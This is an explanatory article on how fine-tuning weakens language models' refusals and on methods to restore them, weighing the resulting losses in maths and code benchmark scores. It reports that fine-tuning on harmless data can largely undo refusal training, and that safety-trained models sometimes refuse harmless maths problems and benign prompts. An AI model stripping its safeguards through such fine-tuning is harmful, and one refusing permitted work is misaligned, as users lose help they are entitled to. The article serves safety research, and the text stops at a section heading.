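# Restoring safety in fine-tuned language models: what it costs in maths and code performance

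## What fine-tuning does to safety, and what restoring it means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that training sets. Companies that release these models usually train them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, such as requests for working malware. Anyone who has the weights, or can use a company's training service, can then train the model further on their own examples. This is called fine-tuning, and it is a common way to make a general model better at one kind of work, such as maths, programming or long reasoning. Fine-tuning often also makes the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. Developers can restore the refusals afterwards, but some methods also remove part of the new skill, and researchers disagree about why.

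### Three states of one model

An *aligned model* is the released version, trained to refuse harmful requests and not yet adapted to a task. Further training on maths, code or reasoning examples produces the *fine-tuned model*. *Safety restoration*, also called "realignment", is anything a developer then does to bring the refusals back, and it produces the *restored model*.

The two numbers that matter in each state are the model's score on a task benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with checkable answers, and its *harmful score*, which is the percentage of harmful test requests to which it gives an answer judged harmful. A lower harmful score is safer. Careful studies also check for *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have a harmful score of zero but be useless.

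### How the weights change

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the answers in the training examples become likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the aligned weights as $\theta$ and the fine-tuned weights as $\theta + \Delta\theta$. Training then amounts to choosing the change $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

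Here $u_i$ is a user's request, $s_i$ the standing instructions placed before it, $a_i$ the target answer and $m$ the number of examples. The change $\Delta\theta$ is the *task update*, also called delta parameters or a task vector. The formula has terms only for the training answers, so if the examples include no harmful requests, it does not penalise a change that happens to weaken refusals.

In *full fine-tuning*, training may change every weight of the model. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, trains far fewer numbers. Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply an input by a matrix of weights $W$. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze $W$ and trained two thin matrices beside it, $B$ and $A$, which gives the layer the effective weights

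$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The constant $\alpha$ scales the update. $B$ starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the aligned model. $A$ reduces the layer's input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns each number into a movement along one direction of the layer's output. The *rank* $r$ caps the number of independent directions in which the update can change the layer.

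A 4096 × 4096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights. A rank-1 update to it needs only 8,192 numbers, 4,096 each in $B$ and $A$. A rank-32 update needs 262,144, still under 2% of the full matrix. On GPT-3, whose matrices can have a rank of 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried.

After training, a developer can add the LoRA term to $W$, and the merged matrix has the same shape as a fully fine-tuned one. Subtracting the term gives back the aligned model, including its refusals. This is the easiest way to restore safety, but it also removes all of the skill the model gained from fine-tuning.

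### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Training on harmful answers predictably makes a model harmful, but training on harmless data can do so too. To test this, Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. They had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, using the usage policy, the request and a marking scheme. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

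They then fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers, in a single pass through the data. The harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, or from one request in 330 to 53. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's own service, went from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, another general instruction set, had a somewhat smaller effect on both. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data helped GPT-3.5 Turbo only in part: with 250 of them the rate was 21.8%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. (That is prevention, since it happens during fine-tuning. Restoration starts once the damage is there.)

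Those models are now old, but the finding has held up on later ones. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained every weight of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and its harmful score rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, the same treatment took it from 7.3% to 63.6%. They report the harmful score under the name attack success rate:

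$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{Judge}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)) = \text{unsafe}\right]$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the set of harmful requests, $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's answer to request $x$, and the bracket equals 1 when the judge, here GPT-4o mini, labels that answer unsafe. The two papers together don't prove that newer models lose their safety more easily. One counts answers labelled "unsafe", while the other counts only those given the top mark on a five-point scale. Guo and colleagues also made five passes through their data, with a higher learning rate (the size of each training step) and smaller batches. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches tend to make the damage worse.

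Choosing harmless training examples carefully reduces the loss of safety but does not prevent it. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely the weight changes they produce resemble those from openly harmful training data. Fine-tuning on the 100 least similar examples still gave a harmful score of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 picked at random.

Refusals seem to depend on a small number of the billions of directions in which a model's weights can move, so a task update in a random direction would barely move the weights along those few. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning can still damage safety, because the curvature of the training objective can bend an update's path towards the sensitive directions even if it starts out clear of them. Under the paper's assumptions, the drift into those directions grows at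 least with the square of training time, and the harm grows with the square of the drift, so early in training the harm grows with at least the fourth power of time. The proof idealises the aligned model as a perfect fit to its safety objectives, so it explains how a sudden failure is possible more than it predicts any given run.

These experiments don't show how restoring safety affects maths and code performance. Alpaca teaches general instruction-following, and in the full fine-tuning runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the model did not improve on anything Guo and colleagues measured. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples. Springer and colleagues list maths problems and code generation among the documented cases of harmless fine-tuning that weakens safeguards. Measuring how restoring safety affects a skill requires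 a run that first added the skill and a benchmark that can detect it.

### What the task benchmarks ask

Five benchmarks recur in this literature. GSM8K is the easiest maths test among them. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues commissioned its 8,500 school word problems for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and they thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. A grader checks only the final answer, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning still counts. The test set has 1,319 problems, according to *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024).

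MATH500 is harder and smaller. It consists of 500 test problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, selected them uniformly at random and moved the other 4,500 test problems into their training set because they needed more training material. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is harder still. It is a three-hour contest with 15 questions, for pupils who have done well in an earlier round. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model is very unlikely to guess an answer correctly.

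For code the usual test is HumanEval. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote 164 programming problems by hand, because the public code in their training data already contained solutions to many existing ones. Each problem gives the model the opening line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs it against unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average. The score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes all the tests. With $n$ attempts at a problem, of which $c$ pass, the estimate is

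$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the problems. For $k = 1$ this reduces to $c/n$, the plain fraction of attempts that work.

GPQA tests scientific reasoning with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34% after more than half an hour each with the open web. Many papers use only the 198 hardest questions, the Diamond subset. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

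Two of the five, GSM8K and HumanEval, no longer separate the strongest models. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated, using what they called a naive extrapolation, that ordinary fine-tuning would need a model with $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. Two years later *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% with 1.3 billion parameters. On HumanEval, *L2MAC* (2023) reached 90.2% with a system built around GPT-4. Both benchmarks can still measure gains and losses in small models that start well below the maximum score, which is how researchers on safety restoration mostly use them.

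### The share of gain kept

Suppose a developer tests one model in all three states and gets the following scores, which are invented.

| State | Maths score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 20 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned | 40 | 30 |
| Restored | 35 | 3 |

Fine-tuning added 20 points of maths, and 15 of them are left after restoration. The *share of gain kept* is

$$\frac{\text{restored} - \text{aligned}}{\text{fine-tuned} - \text{aligned}} = \frac{35 - 20}{40 - 20} = 75\%$$

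If a paper reported only the aligned and restored rows, readers would correctly conclude that the model had become 15 points better at maths and stayed about as safe. They would not see that a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning had been lost. If the restored model had scored 22, the same two rows would still show an improvement, even though 90% of the gain was gone.

Leaving out the aligned model's score is also misleading. The restored model has 35 of the fine-tuned model's 40 points, or 87.5%, which sounds better than keeping 75% of the gain. By the same calculation, a developer who went back to the aligned model would "retain" half the performance but none of the gain. All three scores are necessary, on the same benchmark and under the same test conditions. The share of the gain kept can exceed 100% if restoration improves performance, or fall below zero if the restored model scores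 lower than the aligned model. It means little when the gain is only a point or two, because it then depends on a handful of problems.

### Two questions about LoRA

A developer can use LoRA to learn the task, which limits the rank of the task update, or to restore safety, which limits the rank of the correction. These choices are independent. For example, a developer can train a model on maths with full fine-tuning and then restore its refusals with a rank-1 update, or train it with LoRA, merge the result, and then restore refusals by updating every weight. People often ask whether LoRA is "safer" or "cheaper" than full fine-tuning without separating the two choices.

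When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples, its harmful score was 75.4% with full fine-tuning and 2.4% with LoRA at rank 32. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA score was 44.8%. These results suggest that LoRA does less damage to refusals during fine-tuning, at least when there are few examples, but they don't show how much a LoRA repair would reduce maths or code performance.

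### The models behind the evidence, and five views of the cost

Most public evidence comes from open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, partly because many restoration methods edit weights directly, and outsiders cannot do that to a model behind a company's service. Guo and colleagues tested models of seven and eight billion parameters and say the pattern may not carry over to the largest systems.

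Researchers have proposed five explanations for how restoring safety affects maths and code performance. One is that safety trades off against reasoning accuracy, and the resulting loss is known as the safety tax. Another is that the edits change weights the task needs. A third is that restoration changes the model in too many directions at once, so a correction of very low rank should do less harm. Others argue that safety examples written in a style unlike the model's own answers pull it away from the way it had learned to work. Finally, some think that fine-tuning suppresses refusals without erasing them, which would explain why a few examples can sometimes restore them with little loss of performance.

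## The view that restored safety is paid for in reasoning

The simplest view is that safety and reasoning compete, so the training that restores refusals weakens reasoning. This idea is older than today's *reasoning models*, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study, in 2021, of an "alignment tax", the idea that an aligned model may be weaker than its unaligned version. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) still described such trade-offs as poorly understood, but assumed that they exist, as they do throughout engineering.

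The narrower term "safety tax" comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. It is the fall in reasoning accuracy when safety training follows reasoning training. *SAVeR²* (2026) has a formal version. If $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)$ is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)$ its performance afterwards, then

$$\text{safety tax} = \max\{0,\ \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta)\}$$

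The tax is zero whenever reasoning holds steady or improves, so the definition leaves open whether safety training always carries one.

### The safety tax experiment

Huang and colleagues started from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned from Qwen-32B-Instruct on worked chains of thought. Here Qwen-32B-Instruct is the aligned model and s1.1-32B is the fine-tuned one. They restored safety with full fine-tuning, making five passes through 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The faster of their two runs took ten minutes on eight H200 processors.

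The two runs used different safety examples. For the first, Huang and colleagues built a dataset called DirectRefusal by taking an existing collection of harmful questions with refusals and adding the same short thought before every refusal, "I should not answer this question!" For the second, they sampled 1,000 harmful requests from the dataset that Jiang, Xu and colleagues had released shortly before in *SafeChain* (2025). SafeChain's thoughts are long and differ from request to request. One goes through why someone might want classified information, then the law, then the possible harm, before drafting a polite refusal.

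To get each model's harmful score, Huang and colleagues asked it 1,000 questions from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts, and had a moderation model judge the answers. All figures are percentages.

| s1.1-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned (Qwen-32B-Instruct) | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| Fine-tuned | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
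| Restored with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| Restored with SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than Qwen-32B-Instruct had been before it was trained to reason at length, so the share of gain kept is −37%. With SafeChain, the model kept 69% of the gain, but its harmful score only halved, to 30.8, which was still nearly twice that of the aligned model. The run that restored more safety also lost more reasoning ability, as expected if there is a trade-off between the two.

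Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models of the same size, measuring reasoning only on GPQA. DeepSeek-32B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its large reasoning model R1. LIMO-32B is another Qwen model, fine-tuned on a small set of chains of thought.

| Model | DeepSeek-32B: GPQA | DeepSeek-32B: harmful score | LIMO-32B: GPQA | LIMO-32B: harmful score |
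|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 55.56 | 50.70 | 49.49 | 29.50 |
| Restored with DirectRefusal | 40.40 | 6.30 | 34.85 | 1.20 |
| Restored with SafeChain | 54.55 | 42.10 | 41.41 | 30.50 |

Each lost about 15 points under DirectRefusal, so the large loss was not unique to s1.1-32B. The SafeChain results fit the view less well. DeepSeek-32B lost one point. LIMO-32B lost eight, and its harmful score rose by a point, so it lost reasoning ability without becoming safer. That should not happen if the loss comes from refusing. It looks more like damage from the training itself, whether or not the training succeeds.

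### How short refusals could damage long calculations

Every DirectRefusal example has the same one-sentence thought. Over five passes, the model sees 5,000 demonstrations of thinking briefly and then refusing, and none of working through a problem. Training rewards this only on harmful requests, but the model uses the same weights for maths problems and starts its chain of thought from the same marker, so it may also learn to stop reasoning early on maths.

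A small loss of accuracy at each step could cause a much larger loss on whole problems. Suppose a problem takes eight steps and one wrong step spoils the answer. If each step is right 98% of the time, the whole solution is right with probability $0.98^8$, or 85%. At 95% per step, it is $0.95^8$, or 66%. Losing three points per step therefore lowers accuracy per problem by 19 points, and the gap is wider on longer problems. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never goes back to fix one. Real reasoning models do go back, but a model that stops early loses the chance to.

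On this view, a model should lose a larger fraction of its score on a harder maths test than on an easier one. The s1.1-32B runs fit this prediction. DirectRefusal removed 47% of the model's MATH500 score and 67% of its AIME score, while SafeChain removed 5% and 25%. This is weak support because the AIME set has only 30 questions. The pattern also does not hold outside maths. The model scored much lower on GPQA than on MATH500, yet DirectRefusal removed only 40% of its GPQA score, perhaps because guessing alone earns about 25% there.

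Huang and colleagues did not report how long their models reasoned on maths problems after safety training. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) took a similar measurement in *SAFEPATH*. They applied DirectRefusal and SafeChain to two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and timed them on reasoning benchmarks. The models finished much faster after DirectRefusal, and Jeung and colleagues concluded that they were reasoning less. After SafeChain the time hardly changed.

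They also tested the original models with thinking switched off, by forcing an empty chain of thought. Comparing those scores with the DirectRefusal scores tests the explanation fairly directly.

| Model | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 94.8 | 54.6 | 46.7 |
| 7B after DirectRefusal | 85.0 | 38.9 | 26.7 |
| 7B, original with no thinking | 81.2 | 37.4 | 23.2 |
| 8B, original | 90.4 | 44.4 | 53.3 |
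| 8B after DirectRefusal | 86.6 | 41.4 | 36.7 |
| 8B, original with no thinking | 86.2 | 45.5 | 40.0 |

On every test and for both models, the scores after DirectRefusal are within about four points of the scores with no thinking. Lost thinking time could account for nearly the whole drop in these two cases.

Shorter reasoning can't account for the much larger drop in s1.1-32B. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-32B scored 82.6 on MATH500 with no thinking, and Qwen-32B-Instruct, which never learned to reason at length, scored 65.2. s1.1-32B scored 48.8 after DirectRefusal training. The training may have damaged the weights the model uses for maths, the grading program may have failed to find some of the answers, or the model may have refused maths questions.

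Safety training can make a model refuse harmless maths problems. In another experiment, Jeung and colleagues trained the 8B model on a balanced mixture of harmful requests and ordinary maths problems. For the harmful requests, they trained only the opening of the thought. With the opening "Let's think about safety first", the model scored 84.0 on MATH500, down from 90.4. With "I can't answer this question for safety reasons" it scored 75.8, and with "I think it's a harmful request" it scored 47.6. The models trained on the last two openings immediately refused a currency conversion problem. The training settings were the same, so the wording made the difference. The last two openings gave safer models, with harmful scores of 2.0 and 2.7 on BeaverTails against 7.7 for the first. But the original score was 36.2, so the first opening achieved most of the safety gain with a much smaller loss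 in maths performance.

Shorter reasoning does not always reduce accuracy. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) tested a penalty on words such as "wait" and "hmm" in a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family. The penalty cut about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) from each MATH500 answer and barely changed accuracy. The model presumably kept the steps it needed and dropped repetition, whereas a model that has learned to refuse may drop the calculation. Reasoning can also get worse without getting shorter. Jeung and colleagues' 8B model fell from 53.3 to 36.7 on AIME after SafeChain, the same drop as after DirectRefusal.

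Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, came closer to isolating the effect of refusals without reasoning. They trained models on safe answers to harmful requests and full-length answers to harmless ones, then repeated the training with the reasoning removed from the refusals only. Average reasoning accuracy fell from 67.6 to 64.1 for the 8B DeepSeek model and from 44.0 to 42.0 for a 0.6B Qwen model. Refusals without reasoning therefore appear to lower accuracy even when the harmless examples show the model how to reason at length, but only by a few points, far less than the 31 that s1.1-32B lost. Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking destabilises the model, but say their experiment does not establish this.

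### What the theory proves

The experiments can't show whether a trade-off is built into training. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, approached that question mathematically. They consider a developer who trains on task data and safety data together, minimising

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{safety}}(\theta)$$

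Each $L$ is the average of $-\log p(\text{answer})$ over one dataset, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much safety counts. They define the capability gap $G_f$ as the model's task loss minus the lowest loss that any model could reach. They assume that log-probabilities are bounded, and that the model can represent the ideal answers to both kinds of prompt. They also assume that training finds the exact minimum. Then

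$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both datasets}} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat{D}(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs in the safety data, $\hat\mu(x)$ is the target distribution of answers to $x$ under the safety data, and $\mu_f(x)$ is the target distribution under the task data. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

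The proof compares the trained model with an imaginary one that gives the ideal task answer to every task prompt and the ideal safety answer to everything else. The trained model minimises the combined loss, so its combined loss can't be higher than the imaginary model's. The imaginary model is perfect at the task and falls short on safety only for prompts that occur in both datasets with different ideal answers. The trained model can therefore lose at most $\lambda$ times that shortfall on the task.

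A coding dataset and a safety dataset could conflict on a request for a program that scans a network for open ports, because the first might contain an answer and the second a refusal. When they conflict, raising $\lambda$ improves safety but also raises the limit on how much capability the model can lose.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the loss, so it doesn't show that any loss occurs, let alone that safety must reduce reasoning ability. If no prompt is in both datasets, the sum is empty and the bound is zero. Since the gap can't be negative, the model then loses nothing. School algebra and requests for malware hardly overlap, so the theorem, taken literally, gives a reason to expect that safety training won't reduce performance on most maths, provided that the developer trains on both datasets together.

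Huang and colleagues' safety training used only the second term of the objective, so nothing penalised a loss of maths performance. Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals in a similar way. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent both sets of ideal answers and that training optimises it perfectly, so training on one prompt never has to affect the answer to another. In real networks, training on one prompt does affect answers to others, which can help or harm performance.

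Chen and colleagues analysed a second strategy, in which the developer trains only on the task but keeps the weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of the aligned model. The safety loss then rises by at most $L_s\epsilon$, where $L_s$ measures how steeply that loss changes near the aligned weights. Their bound for the task is again an upper limit on the gap, so it does not show that staying close must reduce capability. In their experiments, however, the models learned less of the task than under the first strategy.

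Those experiments are only indirect evidence about maths and refusals. The model was Llama-2-7B, and the "safety" data was Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers from GPT-4. Chen and colleagues measured training losses, not benchmark scores or harmful answers. Their clearest finding supports the role of overlap. The capability gap was smallest for code data, whose prompts had little in common with Orca's, and larger for Alpaca, whose prompts resemble Orca's.

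### Whether the cost is unavoidable

Huang and colleagues wrote that "there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" in the two-stage pipeline they studied. Their evidence that it is unavoidable is thin, because they did not seriously try to avoid it. They used only full fine-tuning, with one learning rate and one number of passes over the data, and never mixed maths problems into the safety data. They acknowledged that safety training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of training the model to imitate examples, might behave differently.

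Other groups have since got much smaller losses. Lee and colleagues applied DirectRefusal to seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Average accuracy on AIME, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA changed by between −4.7 and +1.9 points. The largest Qwen model rose from 76.1 to 78.0. However, it also refused 37.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 0.4%, and still gave harmful answers to 24.4% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, down from 35.1%. These runs show that training on the same refusals can leave maths almost intact, but they don't refute the trade-off, because a gentler treatment that restores less safety should also reduce accuracy less.

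More safety training does not always lower maths scores either. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two 32B reasoning models that other groups had trained for safety, one on 1,000 examples and the other on 15,000. Attacks succeeded 19.3% of the time against the first model and 5.3% against the second. The second model also scored higher on MATH500, at 91.6 against 89.4, and about the same on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The comparison is not a controlled test, because the two datasets differ in content as well as size. But if each gain in safety caused a proportional loss in reasoning, the safer model would be expected to score lower.

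The order of training may matter too. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) mixed safety examples into the reasoning training of a 7B model related to s1.1-32B, instead of adding them afterwards. As few as 50 examples were enough for a low attack success rate, with no reported loss of reasoning. This method prevents the loss of safety rather than restoring it, but the result is evidence against an inherent conflict between safety and reasoning.

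### The dispute over SafeChain

SafeChain had already reported that safety training could leave reasoning intact, or even improve it. To build their dataset, Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, an existing safety dataset, and had a 70B DeepSeek reasoning model answer each one five times. They kept a prompt only if a safety classifier judged all five answers safe, then picked one of the answers at random, which left 40,000 examples. For comparison, they made a second dataset with the same prompts and safe answers from GPT-3.5, which does not write long chains of thought. They then trained the 7B and 8B DeepSeek models on each dataset. The last column of the table shows the share of safe answers to StrongReject, a set of harmful requests.

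| Model and safety data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 83.4 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 36.4 |
| 7B, SafeChain | 83.6 | 33.3 | 63.4 | 39.6 | 53.4 |
| 7B, GPT-3.5 answers | 79.4 | 33.3 | 62.2 | 14.5 | 95.2 |
| 8B, original | 86.6 | 16.7 | 45.1 | 40.4 | 46.6 |
| 8B, SafeChain | 83.2 | 43.3 | 54.9 | 40.5 | 62.3 |
| 8B, GPT-3.5 answers | 70.0 | 16.7 | 51.2 | 17.4 | 98.1 |

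The GPT-3.5 rows are good evidence for the safety tax, because the models became very safe but lost more than half of their LiveCodeBench score. The SafeChain rows show little overall loss, but a much smaller gain in safety. Some of the score increases probably don't reflect greater skill. Safety examples are unlikely to have taught the 7B model enough programming to raise its HumanEval score by 24 points, and formatting problems may have made the original score too low.

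Huang and colleagues presented their own SafeChain run as contradicting Jiang and colleagues' claim. In that run, s1.1-32B lost 7.09 points on average and got worse on all three benchmarks. But they used only 1,000 harmful requests, while the full dataset is 40 times larger and, as Lee and colleagues note, includes harmless requests, which help a model keep its ordinary behaviour. They also tested different models. On DeepSeek-32B, the closest of their three to the models in the original study, the loss on GPQA was 1.01 points, or two questions if they used the 198-question Diamond subset, as the scores suggest. Huang and colleagues conjectured that SafeChain did less harm there because a DeepSeek model had written its answers, so the text was already familiar to DeepSeek-32B. The harmful score also fell less, from 50.7 to 42.1, which they took as a sign that the trade-off still held.

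## The view that the cost comes from editing weights the task needs

A developer who has a fine-tuned model's weights can also restore its refusals without retraining it. Direct edits change the weights by arithmetic, usually in seconds or minutes, and never show the fine-tuned model an example of a refusal. Some of these edits still remove much of the skill the model gained from fine-tuning, so short refusals in training data can't be the whole explanation for the loss. Another view is that performance falls because the edit changes weights the task needs. If so, an edit confined to other weights should reduce performance only slightly.

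A short calculation shows why the location of an edit matters. By the end of fine-tuning, the weights are usually close to a minimum of the task loss, where very small movements make almost no difference. If an edit then moves the weights by $e$, the task loss rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top H e$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A large edit along a flat direction barely raises the loss, while a small edit along a sharply curved one can raise it a lot. Doubling the whole edit roughly quadruples the increase in loss.

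### The safety vector

RESTA, Safe LoRA and IRR, three editing methods from 2024, all start from the *safety vector*, which is the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of an unaligned one:

$$\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}}$$

The safety vector has one entry for each weight, giving the direction and distance that weight moves from the unaligned model to the aligned one. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) made the unaligned model by fine-tuning a copy of the aligned one, so that the two would differ mainly in safety. Using the base model, which is the model before its developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, would mix helpfulness with safety, because that training also made the model more helpful. A developer needs to compute the vector only once for each aligned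 model, and can then use it to repair any number of fine-tuned versions.

### RESTA: adding the safety vector back

Bhardwaj and colleagues named their method RESTA, for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". They assume that fine-tuning makes the change the task needs, $\delta_{\text{task}}$, and also moves the weights backwards along the safety vector by some amount $\lambda$:

$$\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \delta_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

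RESTA adds $\gamma$ times the safety vector, which leaves

$$\theta_{\text{restored}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \delta_{\text{task}} - (\lambda - \gamma)\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

If $\gamma$ equalled $\lambda$, the damage would disappear and the change for the task would remain intact. A smaller $\gamma$ leaves some of the damage in place, and a larger one adds changes that the model doesn't need. But nobody knows $\lambda$, and a single number is unlikely to describe the damage to every weight. Bhardwaj and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.5$ for every task.

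Before adding the safety vector, a developer can use DARE to randomly drop part of the task update. DARE sets each entry of the update to zero with probability $p$ and divides the remaining entries by $1-p$, so the update stays the same on average. Bhardwaj and colleagues set $p$ to 0.3. They reasoned that fewer entries would then interfere with the safety vector.

They also tried different strengths on a model fine-tuned on Chinese instructions. Its task performance stayed close to the original until $\gamma$ reached 1, by which point the model was about as safe as the aligned one. A wide range of strengths was therefore acceptable for this model.

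### Safe LoRA: projecting the task update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, edit the task update one layer at a time. Let $V$ be the part of the safety vector that belongs to one layer, written as a matrix, and let $\Delta W$ be the task update to the same layer. They build the projection matrix

$$\hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $\hat{C}$ keeps the part of the update that lies in the space spanned by the columns of $V$ and discards everything else. Hsu and colleagues treat this space as the safe one. Because projection can also discard what the task needs, they apply it only to layers where the update and its projection point in sufficiently different directions:

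$$\frac{\langle \Delta W,\ \hat{C}\Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert\hat{C}\Delta W\rVert_F} < \tau$$

The numerator multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. Each $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the length of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ratio is therefore a cosine, and equals 1 when the update lies entirely in the safe space. Raising the threshold $\tau$ puts more layers below it, so Safe LoRA projects more of the model.

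The matrix inverse is slow to compute, so Hsu and colleagues also propose a shortcut that is about 250 times faster:

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

In their tests, the shortcut often balanced safety and usefulness better than the exact version. They use the base model as the unaligned one by default, because developers of open models usually release both the base and aligned versions.

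### IRR: removing the entries that conflict with safety

*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents IRR ("identify, remove, and recalibrate"), a method meant to find the individual entries of the task update that damage safety.

It starts with the signs. If an entry of the task update has the opposite sign to the same entry of the safety vector, fine-tuning moved that weight in the unsafe direction. IRR marks every entry for which

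$$\delta_{\text{task},i}\cdot\delta_{\text{safe},i} \le 0$$

where $\delta_{\text{task}}$ now stands for the whole task update, including any damage to safety.

Many of the marked entries will hardly affect refusals, so IRR ranks them by Fisher information, which measures how strongly each weight influences the probability of a refusal:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x_n)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

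Each $x_n$ is a harmful request and $y$ a safe refusal. Wu and colleagues calculate the scores on the aligned model, so they can reuse them for other fine-tuned versions. They then set the top $\rho$ per cent of the marked entries to zero, which returns those weights to their aligned values.

The last step adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Suppose IRR removes entry $i$, whose value was $d_i$. The best adjustment is the movement $e$ that keeps $\tfrac{1}{2}e^\top He$ as small as possible while moving weight $i$ by exactly $-d_i$. Solving that problem gives

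$$e = -\frac{d_i}{[H^{-1}]_{ii}}\,H^{-1}_{:,i}$$

Here $H^{-1}_{:,i}$ is column $i$ of the inverse Hessian, which shows how much each of the other weights should move to make up for removing weight $i$. Wu and colleagues estimate $H$ from examples of the task, such as maths problems, so IRR needs some task data as well as harmful requests and refusals, whereas Safe LoRA needs only the weights.

### The same edits on four weights

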